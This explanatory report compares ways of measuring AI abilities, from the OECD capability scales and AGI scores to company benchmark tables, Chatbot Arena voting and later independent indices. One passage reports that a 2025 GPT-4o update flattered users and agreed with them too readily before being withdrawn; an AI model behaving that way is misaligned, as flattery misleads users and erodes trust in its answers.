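The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA school tests, released its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each, covering abilities from language to robotics. Level 1 covers things AI mastered long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 means that AI can do everything people can do in that area.

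The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and that 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used benchmark results where these existed and their own judgment elsewhere, notably for social interaction and creativity. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, so they don't cover o3 or DeepSeek R1.

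According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, GPT-4o got a 3 for language because it had broad knowledge of the world and worked well in many languages. The experts placed it on the border with level 2 because it reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't keep learning. The overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level reliably, but according to the description of the method, AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. Under that stricter rule, language would presumably have got a 2 as well.

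The OECD's social scale covers embodiment, social memory, identity, communication, emotional skills, perception of others and social problem solving. GPT-4o got a 2. It had a strong social memory, but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got a 2, but it had a body, a basic identity and some social perception, and was worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

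The level 2 rating for problem solving describes symbolic programs, not language models. These programs follow explicit logical rules and are better than people at narrow jobs such as planning deliveries. Language models can handle problems stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 skill, but the experts found even an early version of o1 too brittle. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1.

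The table separates the published ratings from those the experts gave to language models.

| Scale | Published rating | Systems behind it | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games | 2 |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems | no separate rating |
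| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, AIBO | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs | 1 |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms | no separate rating |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | no separate rating |

The published ratings make AI look more even than the language models of the time were. Language models ranged from 1 to 3, but the ratings also counted other kinds of software that were stronger in problem solving and creativity, where language models were weak.

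### What a rating of 2 means

The levels mark stages in the development of AI, not percentiles of human performance. The experts put what AI could already do at the bottom of each scale and what it still couldn't do at the top. The OECD acknowledges that this is why every rating came out as a 2 or a 3, so the narrow range isn't evidence that AI's abilities are even.

A score of 2 also represents a different distance from human ability on different scales. For example, the scales place progress on made-up facts at different levels. On the metacognition scale, a system begins to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3. On the language scale, critical thinking appears only at level 5, and on the knowledge scale, hallucinations last until level 5. The same improvement could therefore be a middle step on one scale and the final step on another. The OECD adds that some scales compare AI with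 average people and others with experts.

The problem-solving scale depends heavily on how a problem is presented. Level 1 includes precisely specified mathematical problems, level 2 problems use the standard concepts of a field, and level 3 includes word problems in everyday language. At the higher levels, a system has to notice and define problems in messy social situations. The Riemann hypothesis seems to be a level 1 or level 2 problem on this scale, because mathematicians have had an exact statement of it since 1859. A model could prove it and still rate below a person who notices that two colleagues aren't speaking and works out what to do.

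Level 5, the top of the social scale, is also beyond people. It requires "unlimited, adaptive social memory" and instant solutions to even the most complex social situations. An ordinary person would therefore probably rate below 5, so GPT-4o was probably less than three levels behind an ordinary person.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how close AI is to matching the abilities of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how closely people's scores on different tests correlate and underlies most major intelligence tests. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

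| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

One of the two models came out before early 2025 and the other after, so the leading models of that period would presumably have scored somewhere in between. Both are from OpenAI, so the scores can't show whether different companies' models have different profiles.

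GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Tests of this ability include recalling the gist of a story later or applying a user's preferences over time without a reminder. A scaffold that keeps notes, like the one Claude had for Pokémon, can partly make up for this weakness.

The profile can't show whether models are better at reasoning than at dealing with people, because it includes theory of mind in the reasoning domain. Theory of mind shares the domain's ten points with deduction, induction, planning and adapting to feedback. Some other social skills are scored in different domains, such as recognizing facial expressions under visual processing and keeping up a natural conversation under auditory processing.

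Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for reasoning, which implies that it earned nothing for theory of mind, although it had matched or beaten people on most of Strachan and colleagues' tests of it. Hendrycks and colleagues must have used harder tests or a stricter pass mark, so their zero doesn't mean that GPT-4 had no theory of mind.

Hendrycks and colleagues include no domain for tool use. The closest item, moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, counts toward speed. They deliberately measured basic mental abilities instead of skills with direct economic value, so a model could in principle score 100 without being tested on serving customers or filling in tax forms.

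### How an average hides a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages. For n scores s, each from 0 to 100, the average is:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as p falls. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. A model that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while a model that scores 50 on both averages 50 whatever the value of p.

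GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean of its ten domain scores is also zero, however well it does on the other nine. Fourati reports 16% instead, because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny constant to keep the formula from failing. The constant is arbitrary, and one a thousand times smaller would cut the result to 8%.

Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, far below their ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (Fourati's figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

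Nearly all of GPT-5's loss comes from memory storage, where it scores zero. Its other nine scores have an ordinary average of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, so they are only moderately uneven. Fourati also considers a hypothetical GPT-6 that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be just three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

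Which average is better depends on the work. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as when poor working memory limits reasoning, and that the weakest part often limits a whole system. This is convincing for a job that needs all ten abilities. But the zero for long-term memory hardly matters to someone who only wants an answer to a single mathematics question.

Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 92.5% on the same puzzles, but that does not mean it was 92.5% of the way to general intelligence.

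The measure also does not separate weakness from unevenness. A model that scored 24% in every domain would get the same 24% as GPT-5, although its profile would be flat. The jaggedness index avoids this problem because it measures only unevenness.

### People and models on the same questions

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, with 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students. The benchmark divides metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness into 15 functions. One of the social questions asks where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is.

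The full benchmark has 14,381 items, so people answered a selection of 153, which took up to five hours. The best model scored 66.8% overall on these, compared with 66.7% for the engineers, 65.8% for the doctoral students and 62.7% for the high-school students. The median model scored 57.9%. On nine of the 13 functions in the comparison, the top model score exceeded every human group's average.

In one respect, nine out of 13 understates how well the models did, because no model could have beaten the human score on two of the functions. Three people who tried the questions in advance got everything right on those two, so Li and colleagues left those functions out of the test for the 36 people and assumed a human score of 100%. The top model score was higher than the human score on nine of the 11 functions that the 36 people took.

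But the comparison sets the best of 18 models, possibly a different one for each social function, against the average of 12 people. Each function also had only ten questions. If 18 equally good models each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly and made independent errors, the top scorer would get about 78% on average. The median model is a fairer comparison, and it beat people on only one function, judging whether a text comes from a model's training, testing or everyday use.

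Li and colleagues report that the median model beat the best human result on social awareness as a whole by 26.9% but didn't beat people on any of the four social functions, and these two results are hard to reconcile. If the overall figure is correct, the median model's profile would be clearly uneven, ahead of people in social awareness and behind them in metacognition and self-awareness. But the gap in self-awareness is probably largely due to one of the assumed scores of 100%, since people took a real test of only one other self-awareness function.

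Li and colleagues also report that the range of scores, averaged over the functions, was 45.27 points for models and only 9.44 for the human groups. These ranges appear to run from the worst model to the best on each function, so they don't measure how unevenly a single model performs across functions.

The comparison is misleading even as a measure of how much models differ from one another. Each of the 18 models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5, was scored individually, whereas each human score was an average of 12 people, which evens out individual differences. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the range among 18 individuals would be about seven times as wide as the range among three such averages. The reported ratio is less than five, so these figures don't show that models vary more than people.

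No one company's models showed much sign of an advantage in social skills. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.5% for social awareness, Claude Sonnet 4 60.0%, DeepSeek R1 57.8% and GPT-5 56.5%. The gap between two models from the same company could be wider. For metacognition, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.1% and the larger Claude Opus 4.1 scored 45.1%.

### Abilities inferred from test questions

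*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) covers three Gemini models and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 nano). As in ADeLe, language models rated the demands of each of the 19,535 questions. The researchers grouped these demands into eight abilities and estimated all eight together, which ADeLe did not do.

Their method assumes that a strong ability can only partly make up for a weak one. For each ability that a question requires, they subtract the demand from the model's level to get a margin m. They then combine the margins for all K abilities and turn the result into a chance of success:

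z = α − log[ (1/K) × Σ e^(−mₖ) ]

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant α is the same for every model. Suppose α is zero and a question requires two abilities. The model exceeds the required level by three in one and falls short by two in the other, so the margins are +3 and −2. This gives z = −1.3 and a 21% chance of success, whereas averaging the margins would have predicted 62%. The researchers chose this rule because it worked well on simulated models with known abilities, but they haven't established that real models succeed and fail in the same way.

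The table gives averages for the six systems. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among questions that require the ability.

| Ability | Accuracy | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
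| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The models answered almost the same share of questions correctly for language as for planning, but their estimated levels are two points apart. This gap comes from the demand ratings, so it depends on whether a given level is equally hard for every ability. The researchers say they don't assume this, and they tested no people. Their results therefore show that the models handled higher demands in social cognition than in planning, but not that the models are further ahead of people in social cognition.

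The questions were also mostly text, with little interactive tool use or long-term planning, and the models had no scaffold. A scaffold that keeps track of objects or lists the available actions could make up for some of the weaknesses at the bottom of the table. One of those weaknesses, planning, has already shrunk in a newer model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for it, well above the next-best system's 2.37 and slightly above the six systems' average for social cognition.

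### Why the results for social ability differ

| Source | What counts as social ability | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Embodiment, memory, identity and four social skills | Experts' descriptions of five levels | 2 out of 5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mainly theory of mind, as part of reasoning | A well-educated adult | No separate score |
| Li and colleagues | Written questions on beliefs, hints, customs and social cues | 36 people | Best models ahead, typical model unclear |
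| *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* | Mostly written questions on beliefs, emotions and social norms | Demand ratings by language models | Second of eight abilities |

Most of the disagreement is over what counts as a social skill. GPT-4o lost credit on the OECD's scale for having no body and no identity, but it needs neither to answer a written question about someone's beliefs. The age of the models explains much less, since GPT-4o mini, released before the OECD's experts settled their ratings, was also comparatively strong in social cognition in the 2026 workplace study.

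The OECD's experts seem to have been wrong that AI "lacks theory of mind", judging by GPT-4's scores on Strachan and colleagues' tests. Their low rating of AI's social skills is better supported as a judgment of behaviour. Level 3 on the social scale includes coordinating turns at an intersection, but GPT-4 didn't take turns in the Battle of the Sexes game until researchers had it predict its partner's next move.

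An employer could get opposite advice from these measures. The OECD (2026) later used the nine scales to estimate how exposed different jobs are to AI, and found AI furthest from meeting the demands of occupations that need interpersonal understanding, contextual judgment and responsibility. By contrast, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* gave GPT-4o mini a suitability score for building rapport that was about as high as any the four weaker systems got for any activity. Neither result is based on observing a model build rapport with people. The written tests are probably the better guide for answering customers' messages, since that work doesn't require a body. The OECD's broader definition is closer to what nursing or teaching a class requires.

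## Company score tables and public voting

Between February and April 2025, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published tables or charts of benchmark scores when they announced new models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had top scores between 83% and 85%. But xAI got its score by taking a vote over 64 attempts per question, and Anthropic by choosing among 256 attempts. Companies also advertised their models' rankings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes that mainly measures which answers people like.

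### GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written to be hard to answer with a web search. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people with PhDs in the relevant fields scored 69.7%.

SWE-bench Verified tests programming. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's 500 tasks are real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then edits the code, and a program runs tests on the result. Developers reviewed every task, but Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% still contain errors. The benchmark has no human baseline.

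The table shows the scores that companies published at launch, with the settings behind them.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Setting | SWE-bench Verified | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, reasoning on | 84.6% | Majority vote over 64 attempts | | |
| Grok 3, reasoning off | 75.4% | Not stated | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, highest score | 84.8% | 256 attempts, a scoring model picks | 70.3% | Custom scaffold with several attempts |
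| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary score | 78.2% | One attempt, extended thinking | 62.3% | One attempt, simpler scaffold |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | No reasoning | 38.0% | "Best internal performance" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | No majority vote | 63.8% | Custom scaffold, no details |
| o3 | 83.3% | High reasoning effort | 69.1% | High effort, 477 tasks, no custom scaffold |

The four highest GPQA scores fall within 1.5 points of each other, or three questions out of 198. Even with identical settings, a score of 84% on a test this short has a margin of error of about five points either way. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) included no SWE-bench score, so nobody could use the launch tables to compare Grok with the other models on this kind of programming.

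### Attempts, votes and thinking budgets

In the simplest setting, the model gets one attempt per question. Testers may repeat the whole test and average the results to reduce the effect of luck, but the model gets no benefit from the extra tries.

A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model can write before it answers. Developers could set Claude 3.7 Sonnet's budget as high as 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy on mathematics questions rose by about the same number of points each time the number of thinking tokens doubled. Claude usually stopped before using the whole budget.

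In a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times, and its most common response counts as its answer. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right in 40% of its attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 20%, and scatters the rest over many other answers. Over 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 26 times and the most common wrong answer about 13 times. The vote will therefore be right about 98% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

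Voting can also lower the chance of success. If the two percentages were reversed, with the right answer at 20% and one wrong answer at 40%, voting would cut the chance of success from 20% to about 2%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the model would average 30% with one attempt and 50% with a vote. The average would rise because voting makes success nearly certain on the first kind, while the model has less to lose on the second, which it usually gets wrong anyway.

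Anthropic got its 84.8% differently, by using a separate scoring model to pick the highest-rated answer from many attempts. Neither method uses the answer key, unlike pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. With up to 64,000 thinking tokens per attempt at $15 per million, 256 attempts could cost as much as $246 per question, compared with about $1 for one attempt. Anthropic also said that the released model didn't offer this feature, so 78.2% is the better guide to what a customer could expect.

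With one attempt each, the four reasoning models' scores were further apart than their best scores. Anthropic's comparison table lists Grok 3 at 80.2%, between Claude's 78.2% and o3's 83.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude by almost six points on a single attempt, although its best score was slightly lower than Claude's.

### Scaffolds and missing tasks

On SWE-bench, the scaffold determines how a model searches the code, which tools it has and whether it can try again, and it can affect scores as much as the difference between companies. According to Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*, o3-mini scored 49.3% in Anthropic's comparison, 13 points below Claude's ordinary score. Three days later, OpenAI listed the same model at 61.0%, which would reduce Claude's lead to about one point. OpenAI called its figure the "best internal performance", so a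 better scaffold probably explains most of the difference.

Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, reported Google's 63.8% "with a custom agent setup" but didn't describe the setup. For a later version of the model, Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* lists 59.6% with one attempt and 67.2% with several. With several attempts, the model generates multiple solutions and rescores them using its own judgment (Google DeepMind, *Enhanced reasoning*). The launch figure falls between these two results, so it's hard to tell which method the custom setup resembled more.

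Companies also left out tasks that didn't run properly on their own computers. This seems to be why Claude's score without the custom scaffold is 63.7% in *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a later history of the models, but 62.3% in press reports. Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks, and 63.7% of 489 is the same number of tasks as 62.3% of 500. The lower figure apparently counts the 11 missing tasks as failures.

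o3's score of 69.1% is based on 477 tasks, according to OpenAI, so it solved about 330. Its score on all 500 would have been somewhere between 66% and 71%, depending on the 23 missing tasks. Claude's would have been between 62% and 65%. o3 would thus still have been ahead, if only slightly in the worst case. In practice, the missing tasks probably mattered little. Epoch AI notes that leaving out 16 tasks changed GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points.

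Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

### Claude's weaker contest mathematics

The next table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two OpenAI models and shows one difference too large for these settings to explain. Where the setting is known, the scores are from runs without votes or repeated attempts. Claude's AIME score is from R&D World.

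| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 78.2% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 87.3% | 79.7% | 49.3% or 61.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36.7% | 71.4% | 38.0% |

Claude was 26 points behind o3-mini in contest mathematics, about level with it in science, and level or ahead in programming. This fits Anthropic's statement that it had put less effort into competition problems. Contamination of the 2024 exam may account for some of the mathematics gap, but 26 points is a lot for contamination alone to explain.

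The difference between OpenAI's two models was even larger, at 51 points in mathematics. A buyer in March 2025 would have learned more about a model's mathematical ability from whether it was a reasoning model than from which company made it.

### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 with a chart of AIME 2025 results, in which two versions of the model beat o3-mini. The highest scores were 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. As Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains, both were "cons@64" scores, short for consensus at 64, which means a majority vote over 64 attempts. The chart included no such score for o3-mini. With one attempt each, o3-mini at high effort scored 86.5%, Grok 3 mini 82% and Grok 3 77.3%.

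Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) quotes both posts and a third person, who had drawn a fuller version of the chart. That person thought Grok looked good in it, but that OpenAI's own use of extra computing for o3-mini deserved more scrutiny.

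Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published scores of this kind. mlx.void.app's *Reasoning & test-time compute* reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a program picked the best of 1,000. However, OpenAI had compared its own models with each other, while xAI had given its own model 64 attempts and a rival's model one. xAI's practice is worse because the reader can't tell how much of the lead comes from voting.

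Power's criticism of the chart was therefore fair, but the claim that o3-mini was better in every evaluation was overstated. On GPQA Diamond, Grok 3 scored 80.2% with one attempt and o3-mini scored 79.7%, which is a tie. Even on AIME 2025, o3-mini led Grok 3 by fewer than three of the 30 problems.

A fair comparison would give every model the same number of attempts and summarize the results in several ways. Microsoft Research did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o1, o3-mini and others. It ran each model repeatedly on mathematics, science, planning and spatial tasks, then calculated the average, the majority vote, and the best and worst results. The average is closest to what a user gets from asking once, while the worst result, like pass^k, measures reliability.

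### Voting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids answer keys altogether. A user writes any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMArena, the organization that runs it, then uses all the votes to give each model a rating R, so that the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

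The ratings depend only on votes comparing models, so they have no human baseline or fixed top score. xAI reported a rating of 1,402 for Grok 3 in February 2025. In late March, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,437, ahead of a new version of GPT-4o with 1,406, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. A 31-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini to GPT-4o about 54% of the time.

That margin is small, though Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading by a significant one. It is also far smaller than the gap in science. OpenAI's February table listed an earlier GPT-4o at 53.6% on GPQA Diamond, 30 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The new GPT-4o may have improved, but it wasn't a reasoning model. Few of the questions people ask a chatbot need graduate-level physics, however. Two models of quite different abilities may both answer an everyday request well, and the vote then depends on something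 else.

The Arena also has separate rankings for categories such as coding, which could show where a model is stronger or weaker, but Grok 3 came first in all of them. In *Go Grok Yourself*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the Arena still useful but doubted that the coding or overall rankings made much sense in detail. A model that leads every category may be better at everything, or voters may like its style whatever the subject.

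### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies could test unreleased models on the Arena under code names. xAI said that an early Grok 3 had competed as "chocolate". A company could also test several variants, publish the best one's score and withdraw the rest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published on 29 April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that this practice favored a few large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

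The highest of several variants' ratings tends to be too high even if the variants are equally good, because every rating contains some chance error. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this error by entering two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. If 27 identical variants each had a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This effect is modest, since a 20-point lead predicts 53% of votes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4o by only 31 points.

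The paper's other main complaint was about unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. To test the data's value, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it and measured the results on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the Arena. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. A language model judged the answers, so the gain with human voters might be smaller.

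Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. That is a reason to check their numbers, but most of the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

LMArena replied that the paper by Singh and colleagues contained factual errors. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public for over a year, that every company could submit models, and that a company that chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, and said the paper had undercounted them by leaving out models such as Llama. Part of this disagreement is over definitions, since the paper counted models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones.

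LMArena's defense of selection is reasonable, but only if the company releases the model it tested. If 27 variants differ in quality, testing them and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and the winner is better at getting votes. New votes after release also correct some of the chance error. Meta, however, did not release the model it tested. In April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

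### What voters reward

The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick differed most visibly in style. The experimental one wrote long, cheerful answers full of emoji. LMArena had already found in 2024 that an answer's length influenced votes far more than its headings, bold text or lists did, and began to publish rankings that correct for these features. Kavukcuoglu took Gemini's first place as a sign of a capable model with "high-quality style".

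Arena votes are a limited measure of social skill. Voters choose immediately after seeing one or a few replies, while the effects of good support for someone in distress may take weeks to appear. Good support may also be brief or include something unwelcome, which voters may not reward. Most Arena prompts have nothing to do with feelings, so a model can also win votes by being accurate or thorough.

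In an example from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5, a user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 answers in a few sentences, then asks whether the user wants to talk about it or would like a distraction. The reply shown for comparison expresses sympathy and gives six numbered pieces of advice. Many people would find the short reply more tactful, but the long one has the features that LMArena found attract votes.

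OpenAI had human testers compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, and they preferred GPT-4.5 for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. This supports the claim that people liked the model more. It is weaker evidence of greater "EQ", because people may also have liked its wider knowledge or better writing.

Users can like a model that shows poor social skill, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 showed. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had weakened the existing protection against flattery. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial results.

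### What the launch tables left out

OpenAI advertised GPT-4.5's emotional intelligence, but the six benchmarks in its table covered science, mathematics, languages, images and two kinds of programming. xAI suggested that people could ask its search agent for advice about their "social woes", but none of the eight benchmarks in its table tested social skills. The closest to a social test in any of the launches was tau-bench, which scores whether an agent completes a customer's request correctly, not how it treats the customer.

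Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found much the same gap over a longer period. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official announcements and reports, and sorted them into seven types:

- common sense and logic
- mathematics
- images and other media
- programming
- reading comprehension
- general knowledge
- abilities specific to language models, such as safety, tool use and following instructions

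None of the types covers social skill, though a few of the common-sense questions may be about people. The companies adopted no new benchmarks for common sense or reading comprehension after 2023, while they added many for mathematics, programming and images. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses may explain some of these choices. In early 2025, models still scored far below people on informal tests of common sense such as SimpleBench, so the launch tables were missing one of the models' clearer weaknesses.

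The three companies had few benchmarks in common, which made their models hard to compare. They also tended to drop a benchmark after a model had done well on it. On 27 of the 52 benchmarks, at least one model had scored 80% or more. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Launch tables therefore contain mostly new tests that are still hard. Because a company can choose which of these to include, a profile built from its table reflects the company's priorities at least as much as the model's abilities.

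### Independent testing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, solves part of this problem by running the same tests on every company's models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf | Produce office documents, automate business software, answer questions about long PDFs |
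| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Change the code of open-source projects, complete tasks at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt v2 | Complete scientific computing tasks, solve research problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | Answer factual and expert questions without making things up |

Tests that involve tools have 70% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, a big change from the launch tables of early 2025, where most tests were written questions. GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 are now listed as legacy tests. Tests that Artificial Analysis marks as private make up 60% of the index, which makes contamination less likely. Most tests are run more than once per model, and the number of runs is public.

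AA-Omniscience scores hallucination rate separately from accuracy, which the older tables mostly didn't do. A model does better by answering "I don't know" than by inventing an answer. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule while doing it, even if the agent gets the result the user wanted.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. This ranking compares companies better than any of the 2025 launch tables, but the total is an average, so two models with the same total could have different strengths. The category scores are more useful for comparing those strengths. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one number, but it uses a statistical method instead of fixed weights.

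None of the nine tests measures social skill. Artificial Analysis used to run two descendants of tau-bench, about telecom support and banking, but these are now legacy tests as well. Of the tests the company still runs outside the index, HealthBench comes closest to measuring social skill, because it grades how a model replies to people in conversations about their health. But it mostly rewards sound medical advice, and its scores don't affect the main ranking.

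## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or several

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and the data suggest that models differ from one another mainly in overall level. The strongest statistical objection to calling models uneven is that if one number predicts most of a model's scores, a profile of several abilities might be little more than noise. But most of the analyses include no people, so they can't show whether models are uneven by human standards.

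### How closely the scores go together

Epoch AI ranked models on each of more than a dozen benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks. This correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs was 0.73. If scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with this correlation rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time.

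Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Its summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, although its description of the analysis lists the two figures in the opposite order. The difference is small either way, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would.

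### Principal component analysis

Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to find out how many dimensions the scores have. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and usually rescale the columns to the same average and spread. They then look for the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise the differences could always be increased by using larger weights. The resulting weighted total is the first component. The second component is the weighted total that captures as much of the remaining differences as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

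If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is:

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

If ten benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 10% of the variance in standardized scores. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 55%. If every pair has a correlation of 1, it explains 100%, so one number per model is enough to reproduce the whole table.

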